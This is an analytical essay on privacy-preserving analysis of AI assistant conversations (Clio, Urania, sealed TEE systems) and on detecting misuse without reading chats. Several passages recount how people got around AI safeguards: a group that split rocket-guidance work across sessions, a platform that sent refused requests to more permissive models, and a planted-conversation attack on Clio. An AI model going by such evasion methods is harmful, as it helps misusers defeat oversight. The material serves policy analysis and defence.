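Clio does not make Claude non-observable. Anthropic stores the conversations, so its view *V* still contains their full text, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its individual records. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size limit and the audit and links the results to accounts. Clio does restrict what other employees and the public can see. This is useful because most product research no longer requires anyone to read chats, but the protection depends on a model following instructions and Anthropic following its own rules.

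In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the first of these. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed invented medical chats with real ones from a public dataset. Their attacker was an outsider who could add chats to the pool and read the published descriptions. With Claude models running the copy, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom named the illness correctly in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent when guessing from those facts alone. Larger pools gave much better protection. With 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract an illness for 2 per cent of the invented patients, and all the extracted illnesses were correct.

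The auditor did worst. Across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed the illness, and the auditor passed all of them and gave more than half the top score. Its written justifications were that the descriptions contained no names and only common medical conditions. But a few ordinary facts together can identify a person to someone who already knows some of those facts.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but also commented on how feasible such an attack would be. It later had outsiders audit the system, and they could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. Planting enough of them among millions would be difficult, so the practical danger today is probably small. But nobody can say how small, because Clio's instructions don't set a calculable limit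 on what it may reveal.

### Urania's formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues thought formal privacy guarantees were hard to apply to Clio because it produces rich text. Google researchers avoided this problem by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents their system as the first of its kind. The system relies on differential privacy, which limits how far one person's data can change a result.

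Urania begins like Clio, with a summary and an embedding of each conversation. It then chooses the cluster centres with a noisy version of *k*-means, which uses part of the privacy allowance (ε_c). It adds noise to each cluster's size (using ε_size) and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too low. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts (using ε_hist) and keeps the most frequent keywords. Finally, a model writes each cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

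The last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because nothing computed from a protected result can weaken its protection. Even if the model that picks keywords makes mistakes, or a chat contains text designed to manipulate it, one conversation can add at most five entries from a fixed list. The guarantee therefore does not depend on any model working correctly. Its total ε is the sum of the parts, plus 1 for building the keyword list from the conversations.

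Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio. The last column below gives the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found.

| ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

This is a poor trade-off between privacy and detail. A total ε of 5 removes nearly all the topics, yet one conversation can still make a result up to *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest noisy setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the noisy clustering, which put some cluster centres where there were no conversations.

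The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model used as a judge rated Urania's descriptions higher in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but this is weak evidence because it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

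Urania resisted the same attack better than Clio did. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the illnesses that the attacker extracted were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent for Clio. At ε = 50, the figure for Urania also reached 100 per cent with one family of models. Kairouz helped write both papers, though the result at the higher setting is unfavourable to Urania. Better methods may follow. By October 2026, *SHIP* (2026) was comparing five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania.

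### What noise does to large and small counts

Simple counts survive noise much better than clusters do. Suppose a developer has a list of 200 possible faults, and a model files each conversation under one of them or under none. Urania's software would add a random whole number *x* to each total, drawn from the discrete Laplace distribution:

Pr[*x*] = (1 − *e*^(−ε)) / (1 + *e*^(−ε)) · *e*^(−ε|*x*|).

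At ε = 1, the noise is zero 46 per cent of the time and between −3 and 3 about 97 per cent of the time. A count of 10,000 will almost always come out between 9,997 and 10,003, an error of at most 0.03 per cent. A count of three could come out between zero and six. A fault that never occurred has about a 4 per cent chance of showing a count of three or more. If most of the 200 faults never occurred, about seven of them would therefore look at least as common as the one that occurred three times.

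If the developer has no list and wants to discover faults it did not expect, small counts disappear altogether. The mere appearance of a new category would reveal that somebody had raised it, so the software may publish a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold,

τ = ⌈(1/ε) · ln((*e*^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((*e*^ε + 1)δ))⌉.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold τ is 11, and a fault with three cases has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. If each conversation could fall under five categories, the software would have to divide ε and δ by five, and τ would rise to 55.

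The noise therefore hides failures that occur in only a few conversations, but not those that occur in many, even if they are a tiny share of the total. A fault that affects three conversations in a million causes 3,000 cases in a billion conversations, which is too many for noise of this size to hide. A company with a billion users loses very little accuracy in simple counts. A small developer loses more, as does a large one measuring how its assistant performs in a language few people speak.

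Some failures, such as an assistant persuading a diabetic to stop taking insulin, are too serious for a developer to wait for a dozen cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio would also miss a single case, but Anthropic, unlike the developer of a sealed assistant, can search its stored chats in other ways.

### Counting inside sealed machines

Urania protects people from whoever reads its results, but not from the developer, which has to feed it readable chats. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a Google system that also protects people from the developer by counting inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). They assume the operator itself may try to interfere to learn about an individual.

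Before uploading anything, a phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in a TEE. The phone attaches an access policy to its data, listing the programs that may process the data, the ε and δ they must apply, and how many times they may use it. The phone checks that a public transparency log contains both the policy and the key service's software. The key service releases decryption keys only to sealed machines running the listed programs. On those machines, a language model reads one upload at a time and assigns it to a category. Another program counts the uploads in each category, adds noise and releases the totals. Anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and compare digests.

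An operator might try to cancel the noise by repeating the same count many times and averaging the answers. The key service prevents this by recording which data the programs have already used. It keeps that record in the same memory as the keys, so restarting the service to wipe the record would also destroy the keys. An operator could also surround one real upload with fake ones. This defeats a minimum group size, because fake users count towards it. Differential privacy still holds, because its limit applies whatever the rest of the data contains.

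Google has used the system to learn which topics people record in its Recorder app, using a four-billion-parameter model to sort the transcripts. Under the earlier definition, the permitted leakage *L* now includes the noisy totals, and ε limits how much they can reveal about one upload. Cheu and colleagues say that the system does not yet prevent leaks through the length of encrypted data, program timing or memory access patterns. It also runs on the kind of AMD hardware whose protections researchers have broken with physical access.

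Dependence is harder to measure this way because a single conversation seldom shows it. Measuring it requires comparing a person's use over weeks, which normally means linking their chats. Google plans to put an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload so that sealed machines can group one person's data and protect, for example, a whole week of it as a unit. A developer could then count how many people use the assistant more often each month without learning who they are. The developer still would not know whether those people were worse off, because no analysis of chats shows what happened afterwards.

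### Studies of real use

Google has since run Urania on 2.1 million real Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. They did not look at users' images or individual prompts, and they left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

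All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4 per cent more likely. This is far stricter than any setting in the original Urania paper, but the study still produced usable findings. For example, nearly 80 per cent of conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people. The size of the sample helps, and random selection probably does too, because less can be learned about a conversation that may not have been sampled.

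The noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt wording, such as length or share of adjectives. The privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation, not each user, so ε would be 4 for someone with 100 conversations in the sample. The study describes what people asked for, but not how often Gemini made mistakes.

Other large studies have had no formal privacy guarantee. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used software to remove personal details, then had models sort conversations under fixed labels, and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Google's ATLAS project, which covered 15 million interactions, also removed personal details first. Fixed labels leave less room for leaks than free descriptions because they can't include text from a chat, though a rare combination of labels can still single a person out.

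### What an organisation learns about groups

These methods hide individuals but are designed to reveal facts about groups. Suppose a developer learned that ferry crews ask about alcohol tests five times as often as other workers and sold this finding to insurers. The insurers could raise premiums for every crew member, including the man with the blood test, without anyone knowing he had asked a question.

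*Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) argues that such tools reduce privacy to confidentiality and overlook power. One of its examples is Google's Topics system, now retired, which let advertisers target people by interests that the Chrome browser derived from their browsing. Topics reduced the need for tracking cookies but kept the prediction and targeting. The paper also argues that few companies can afford to run the most advanced tools, so the tools may strengthen firms that are already dominant.

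One reply is that a developer that reads everyone's chats learns the same things about groups, and learns individual secrets as well. This is a good answer if the developer would have studied the chats anyway, but a weaker one if the promise of privacy allows a study that the law or public opinion would otherwise have prevented. Businesses see this as one of the uses of these tools.

A developer can also give up some of its advantage by sharing what it learns. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies in spring 2026 using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) identifies them as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic also released aggregate data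 to the public. However, it chose the researchers and can end the arrangement.

Developers can also restrict which questions they ask of the data. Clio, as Anthropic described it in 2024, did not support analysis by geography, whereas the Gemini study ranked countries by how their users edited images. Google's sealed system does not currently make such restrictions visible, though it could. Its public access policies fix ε and δ but omit the prompt the model uses to sort people's data, because the mathematical guarantee holds whatever the prompt is. An operator could switch from sorting recordings by topic to sorting them by religion or trade-union activity, and the log would look the same.

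Adding the prompt to the logged policy would let outsiders see what a company was asking about its users. Those outsiders would still need some power to object, so Murphy and Shrishak want these technologies to be one part of a wider system of rights-based governance.

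## Detecting misuse when the developer cannot read conversations

From noisy counts, a developer could learn that about 3,000 people a week ask its assistant how to make explosives, but not who they are. A developer that polices misuse wants to identify the accounts involved, because its main penalty is closing them.

### How developers police their assistants today

Anthropic's classifiers score messages as they arrive and can stop an answer or alert staff. The company also gets leads from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators review the activity to work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and sometimes shares the findings with governments and other companies.

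Some misuse detection doesn't require reading conversations, because account details can link users to malicious activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had also reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Anthropic also compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. In the second half of 2025, it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearing house for such material.

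In the same six months, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 per cent. That rate is a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken, because the company judged its own decisions and some innocent people probably never appealed. But a developer with no readable record would have little basis for reconsidering a ban.

Developers sometimes refer users to the police. Christakis (2026) found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that the public knows almost nothing about developers' criteria for these referrals, how many they make, or their error rates.

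### A rocket programme spread over many sessions

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group connected an open-source autopilot to a phone-class flight computer, tuned its controls and simulated a flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

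The group hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, which is unsurprising because code that estimates a vehicle's position looks much the same for a rocket as for a delivery drone. Someone had to look at the sessions together to recognise the programme.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but it didn't act in time to prevent a test launch. The launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

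In another case, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. Each request looked routine, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. A classifier that saw only the requests would have had little basis for flagging them.

Investigations like these also expose harmless activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, which Anthropic could not have known without examining them.

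OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China. Users in the first group asked for social media comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans hold this view, so a single comment would not reveal an operation. But the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of American workers, mothers and students. They also uploaded work reports for editing, including plans to avoid detection by Facebook. A user in the second group called the accounts the group ran a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments.

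OpenAI also matched text that ChatGPT had generated to posts on X, which is much easier with a record of the model's answers. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a standard scale of impact. The case is therefore good evidence that reading conversations reveals covert operations, though it does little to show that reading them prevented much harm.

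A developer that sealed conversations but kept ordinary account records could still find some people who misuse its assistant. One biology case in Anthropic's report involved a randomly generated email address and logins through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Meta's system lacks even this option, because its anonymous credentials prevent it from connecting an account to a request.

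### What could leave a sealed machine

A developer that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) has to decide what the TEEs may report about misuse. The first designs in the table report nothing.

| Design | What leaves the TEE | Misuse it can stop | Leakage it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Nothing | Plain requests for dangerous help | None, if refusals look like other traffic |
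| A classifier silently blocks the answer | Nothing | Also requests that fool the model but not the classifier | None, on the same condition |
| Counts | Noisy totals of blocked requests | None directly, but they can reveal a new trick that is spreading | Totals, with each person's effect limited by ε |
| Account flag | One bit about a known account | Repeated misuse, if the developer bans the account | The answer to a yes-or-no question about that person |
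| Flagged excerpt | Readable text | The same, with fewer mistaken bans, and threats that need a human response | The text itself, which others can then demand or steal |
| User report | What the user sends, with proof that it is genuine | Harmful answers by the assistant, but little misuse by its user | Only what the user discloses |

Incognito Chat, Meta's sealed assistant, relies on the first two designs. According to Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, the assistant refuses harmful or illegal questions and steers the conversation elsewhere (MacRumors, 2026). It also appears to use rules separate from the model's training, since the software list in Meta's white paper includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". The encrypted refusal goes only to the user.

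Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, add that a user who repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards is temporarily blocked, and that this too can happen entirely inside the TEE. This is harder than it sounds because the TEE keeps nothing between requests, so it can count only the attempts in the conversation that the phone sends it. Starting a new chat resets the count. Meta's limit on the use of each anonymous credential does at least slow down someone trying hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt.

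In 2007 Tsang and colleagues described anonymous credentials with a blocklist, which let a service ban people without identifying them. Each visit leaves a ticket that nobody can trace to a person. If the visitor misbehaves, the service adds the ticket to a public list, and everyone who returns has to prove mathematically that no ticket on the list is theirs. A sealed machine could add the tickets itself, so the developer would see the list grow without learning whom the machine had banned. The proof takes longer as the list grows, which would be a serious problem for a service with millions of bans. Nobody could warn the police about a banned user either, because nobody would know who the user was.

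The machines in Meta's system receive no information about which user sent a question. To make it possible to flag an account, the phone would have to include an account identifier in the encrypted request, and the machine would release that identifier only when the classifier detected possible misuse.

A flag could also go to someone other than the developer. In July 2026 Meta AI began alerting parents when their children discuss suicide or self-harm with it, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that controls added in October show parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations. A sealed machine could in principle encrypt such an alert for the parent's phone and keep it from Meta. The child would lose some privacy from the parent but none from Meta. Parental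 alerts would not help with an adult who is planning an attack, and sending flags straight to the police would let the state observe users instead of the company.

Users who report a conversation need a way to prove that the text is genuine. The reports that WhatsApp users can turn on include the assistant's answers, but the signature Meta lists for them covers the software, not the text, so someone could edit an answer before giving it to a newspaper. The machine could make such edits detectable by signing a digest of each question and answer, but that signature would also prove to a hostile relative or employer that the conversation was real. Facebook avoided this problem in its encrypted messages with message franking, in which only Facebook can check the proof.

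User reports work well in a messaging app because the person who receives a threat has a reason to report it. In a chat with an assistant, the only other participant is the model. A user may report dangerous medical advice, but will not report their own attempt to build a bomb.

### Why a useful flag cannot be private

Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn about one person, which is also what limits a misuse alert. Let *F* be the event that the developer receives an alert about a certain user. Let *c*₀ be an innocent history of conversations and *c*₁ a guilty one. If everything the developer sees about the user is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then

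Pr[*F* | *c*₁] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*F* | *c*₀] + δ.

Suppose ε = 1 and the system sends an alert about an innocent user once in 10,000 cases. Since *e* ≈ 2.718, it can send one about a guilty user at most about 2.7 times in 10,000, plus δ. Among 1,200 guilty users, it would be expected to catch a third of one person. (The definition used earlier for training compared data with and without a person. Under that version, replacing one history with another takes two steps, and the factor of 2.7 becomes 7.4.)

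A better classifier would not help, because even with a perfect one the sealed machine would have to suppress nearly all of its correct alerts to stay within the limit. Accepting more false alarms would not help much either. The inequality also applies when no alert is sent, with the two histories exchanged. If the system catches 90 per cent of guilty users at ε = 1, it misses 10 per cent, so it can leave at most 2.718 × 10 ≈ 27 per cent of innocent users unflagged and must flag at least 73 per cent.

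If δ is tiny, a detector that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 needs *e*^ε to be at least 0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000, or ε to be at least 9.1. This conflict between detection and privacy is unavoidable. By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds that a user is guilty by Pr[*F* | *c*₁] / Pr[*F* | *c*₀], so a ratio high enough to make the alert worth acting on also means that the developer has learned a lot about what the user wrote.

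If a developer applies ε = 1 to each conversation separately, the factor for someone with ten conversations is *e*¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. This is enough for good detection, but only because the guarantee no longer protects people who use the assistant often. A large δ would also permit detection, but it would equally permit a system that published a fraction δ of its users' chats.

The limit applies only to what the developer sees, so it does not restrict blocking an answer inside the TEE. The classifier can process the whole conversation and block 90 per cent of harmful requests and almost no innocent ones, without revealing anything to the developer. If refusals look like other traffic from outside the TEE, a sealed assistant can prevent misuse as well as its classifier allows, but it cannot reliably identify the person responsible without giving up strong privacy for everyone it checks.

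The working definition of non-observability is more permissive than differential privacy because a developer can satisfy the definition by listing the flag in the permitted leakage *L*. But users would need to know what the flag meant.

### A flag answers whatever question the classifier asks

A flag is one bit, and the classifier's weights determine what it indicates about the user. Depending on the weights, it might mean "this person is developing a weapon" or "this person is organising a strike". The flag, the code that sends it and the network traffic would be identical in both cases.

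A transport authority might ask the developer to flag ferry workers and other ship's crew who drink heavily, and many people would consider that a reasonable safety measure. If the classifier is a language model with written instructions, the developer would have to change only one sentence in those instructions.

Because Meta publishes only digests of its models and system prompts, the public log would show that something had changed, but not what. At present this does little harm to users' privacy from Meta, because the classifiers' verdicts stay inside the sealed machines. If a verdict could leave, Meta could change the question a classifier answers, and outsiders could not read the new one. Meta could also combine the answers. Twenty different yes-or-no questions, asked over twenty weeks, can separate people into about a million (2²⁰) groups.

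Publishing the classifier and its instructions would expose such a change, but it would also let attackers test prompts on their own copy until one passed. Instead, the developer could have several independent organisations privately inspect and sign each version, and WhatsApp would refuse to connect to a machine without all the signatures. Attested software could also cap the number of flags at, say, 2,000 a week. This would prevent the developer from profiling everyone, but 2,000 flags would still be enough to find the organisers of a strike.

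### What happens when almost everyone is innocent

Nobody knows how many users of an assistant are dangerous. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, one in a million of them is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest.

- Dangerous users: 1,200, of whom the classifier flags 1,080.
- Innocent users: almost 1.2 billion, of whom it flags about 1.2 million.

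Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 1.1 million.

If the developer received only the flags, it could not tell the 1,080 dangerous users from the 1.2 million innocent ones. It could ban everyone flagged, ignore all the flags, or demand to see the text. A developer that tries to use one-bit flags is therefore likely to end up asking for excerpts of the flagged conversations. Spending five minutes on each excerpt would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff. They would also read private conversations of about 1,100 innocent people for every dangerous user they found.

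A second classifier could check the flags first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 972 correct flags and 1,200 false ones, which a small team could review. But two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If one flags a novelist's poisoning scene, the other probably will too, so the real number of false flags would be higher.

Developers that can read everything face the same base rates, but they combine the classifier's score with other evidence, such as account history or an outside tip, before anyone investigates. The developer of a sealed assistant has less of this evidence. False alarms do much less damage when the system only blocks an answer. About 1.2 million people a week would receive an unnecessary refusal, which is annoying and occasionally harmful, but no stranger would read their chats.

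### The dispute over Incognito Chat

In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz defends Meta's decision to report nothing. A refusal inside the TEE leaves no data outside it, but a flagged excerpt would give Meta readable data that a court could demand, a hacker could steal or an employee could misuse.

Barczentewicz's best argument is that classifiers can deter people who have done nothing wrong from asking questions. When a language model is used as a classifier, its verdict can change with the phrasing, the context and each update to the model. A woman who wants to ask about mixing two medicines cannot know beforehand whether the classifier will treat her as a possible suicide and pass her words to a reviewer, so she may decide not to ask. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports a similar defence from Cathcart, that people feel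 uncomfortable sharing personal information with a company but still want answers.

Barczentewicz also argues that a reporting classifier would catch few determined criminals, since they would learn to fool it just as they learn to fool the model's own safeguards. This argument is weaker, because people who run an operation for months make mistakes, and an investigator who sees all their sessions can catch them through a single mistake. The influence operators whom OpenAI banned, for example, gave themselves away by uploading their own work reports.

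Social Media Today called the launch of Meta's Incognito Chat "reckless" because people could ask for help with bombs, drugs or money laundering and nobody else would see the answers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks questions to an AI should stay private, but told the BBC that this risked a lack of accountability for its responses. If the model tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug, nobody at Meta will find out unless the user reports it.

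The best evidence for human review comes from the biology cases in Anthropic's report. In May 2026 its classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic found no sign that any of these requests got through, so a sealed assistant with the same classifier would have done equally well up to this point.

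Anthropic's staff investigated further, partly because the grant application named a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid the scientists' content behind a zero-retention service, and the platform's developer later built a system that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In a sealed system, the classifier would have refused the grant application and nobody would have discovered the platform.

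In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably recognise intent in such technical fields. It says that safe access to advanced biology requires information about the user and their institution, along with the "rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

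These cases are strong evidence that investigators find misuse that blocking misses, but weaker evidence that they can stop it. The platform's operator returned within days of the ban, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it doesn't report how many innocent users' conversations its staff read while investigating. It presents the biology cases as evidence of persistent evasion by state-linked researchers, not of an imminent threat.

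Whether a developer should give up reviewing conversations probably depends on what the assistant can do. Incognito Chat takes only text, retains nothing between conversations and can't work on a project over several weeks. It would have been a poor tool for the group in Yemen, which used several coding agents at once. Meta's decision to give up review is therefore fairly easy to defend, but it would be much harder to defend for a leading coding agent or a model that can plan biology experiments.

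Part of Anthropic's remedy would also work in a sealed system. A developer could check a biologist's identity and employer once, then issue an anonymous credential proving that the holder is approved. The system would answer advanced questions only for people with this credential, and the developer would not learn who had asked what. This would keep out unapproved users but would not detect an approved biologist who later misused the access.

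### Apple's plan to scan phones

A similar dispute arose over client-side scanning, in which software on a user's device checks content before encrypting or uploading it. In August 2021 Apple announced that, before uploading photos to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches, after which staff could view low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

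To limit who could choose what the system searched for, Apple also planned to use only fingerprints that child-protection organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied. Critics replied that governments could force Apple to expand the list. Within weeks, researchers had also produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. The next month, in the paper *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson and colleagues argued that client-side scanning would create serious security and privacy risks for everyone, while criminals could evade it. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later said that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

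Apple's software looked for copies of particular images, whereas a classifier that flags misuse of an assistant has to judge what a conversation means. Its false-alarm rate will be far higher than Apple's figure of one in a trillion, and outsiders would find it harder to check what it looks for than to check a list of image fingerprints. If Apple's safeguards were inadequate, a private classifier that flags accounts would be worse than Apple's system.

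One important difference favours the developer of an assistant, which operates one side of the conversation. Apple proposed to inspect photos that its customers had taken or stored, and messaging companies carry words that other people wrote. Christakis and Swire point out that a developer with a sealed assistant produces content it cannot inspect, which has no real equivalent in encrypted messaging. This gives the developer more responsibility for what its model says. That is a good reason to require strong safeguards inside the TEE, but it doesn't follow that the developer must be able to identify the person who asked.

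Christakis and Swire treat the choice as one of proportionality, weighing the benefit to investigators against the harm to the great majority of users, who are of no interest to them. They note that police still have location records, device data and cloud backups. Meta has chosen differently for different products. On 8 May 2026, days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages. Meta said few people had used it, though some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

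### Models that nobody monitors

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without monitoring. OpenAI noted that the Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run themselves. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese researcher building targeting software used both Claude and an open-weight model running on an internal network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people who misuse AI may switch between models at different stages of an operation, so even a developer that reads every conversation may see only part of it.

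This weakens the case for reading everyone's conversations, because careful criminals can leave while ordinary users stay. It doesn't remove the case, because the biologists and weapons engineers in Anthropic's report used false identities, resellers and servers in other countries to reach Claude when they could have used open models. They evidently thought the stronger model was worth the risk. Monitoring is therefore most useful for the most capable models, and it becomes less useful for a task once an open model can do it equally well.

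### Whether privacy and safety can both win

Cavoukian's fourth principle is that good design can provide both privacy and security. This is largely true of preventing misuse of an assistant. A sealed machine can refuse dangerous requests, run a strict classifier, release noisy counts, limit risky features to approved people and perhaps ban users anonymously, all without showing the developer any conversations. A developer that reads chats only because it has not built these safeguards can't claim that safety requires reading them.

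The principle fails when the developer needs to identify a dangerous person from what they wrote. The bound on detection is mathematical, so better engineering will not remove it. The developer can have an informative alert or strong differential privacy for the people it checks, but not both. Prevention would also suffer, because a developer that cannot read chats would have fewer real examples to learn from. Anthropic, for example, used its weapons investigations to build new classifiers. Meta can still learn from people who use its ordinary assistant, but those who intend harm have the most reason to choose the one whose chats it cannot read.

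The loss of safety depends on how often identifying a user prevents harm that refusing the request would not, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on this. Until they do, the most defensible arrangement is to make ordinary conversations unreadable to the developer and monitor only the use of the few capabilities that could contribute to mass casualties or major cyberattacks, with clear notice to the user before monitoring begins. The man with the blood test could then ask his question in private, while a virologist who wanted help with a dangerous experiment would have to accept review.

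## Evidence, legal duties and court orders

A court can order a developer to keep or hand over whatever it stores. Lawyers and police may then read the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the case. But stored conversations also let a family read a model's replies to someone who later died, and let a court judge what a company knew before a shooting. None of this is possible if the assistant stores nothing.

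### An order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang, who handled disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

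The order covered free and paid consumer accounts, small-business accounts and most API traffic. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it even covered temporary chats. If the man with the blood test had asked his question in June 2025 and deleted it the same evening, OpenAI would have had to keep it, even though nobody had accused him of anything.

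The parties agreed to end the obligation as of 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the news organisations named. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

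The news organisations also wanted to read conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. OpenAI had argued that 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. On that figure, about 2,000 of them would be relevant. A protective order restricts what the lawyers who receive the chats may do with them.

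In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had withheld evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that their filing alleged that the company "chose obstruction" and that an employee's testimony contradicted its earlier claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they also accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI did conceal such tools, a narrower search might have been possible from the start, and it would have exposed far fewer bystanders.

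Police requests usually concern one person. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American use of a warrant to have OpenAI identify a user from their prompts. A suspect had told an undercover agent investigating a child-abuse site what he had typed into ChatGPT, including a harmless question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Few people would object to that investigation, but the same method could identify the author of any stored prompt that the police can quote.

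### What a developer without records could hand over

The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their prompts or answers. A company that stores little about its users may have little to produce when ordered to. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

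An assistant would usually have somewhat more than that:

| Kind of assistant | Conversation text | Other records a court might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat account | Yes, along with uploaded files | Account details, internet addresses, safety flags |
| Zero-retention business service | None, apart from any exceptions | Billing records; the customer may have its own copies |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | None | WhatsApp account details, search queries without a name, any addresses that Fastly has logged |
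| Model on the user's device | None at the developer | Whatever is on the device |

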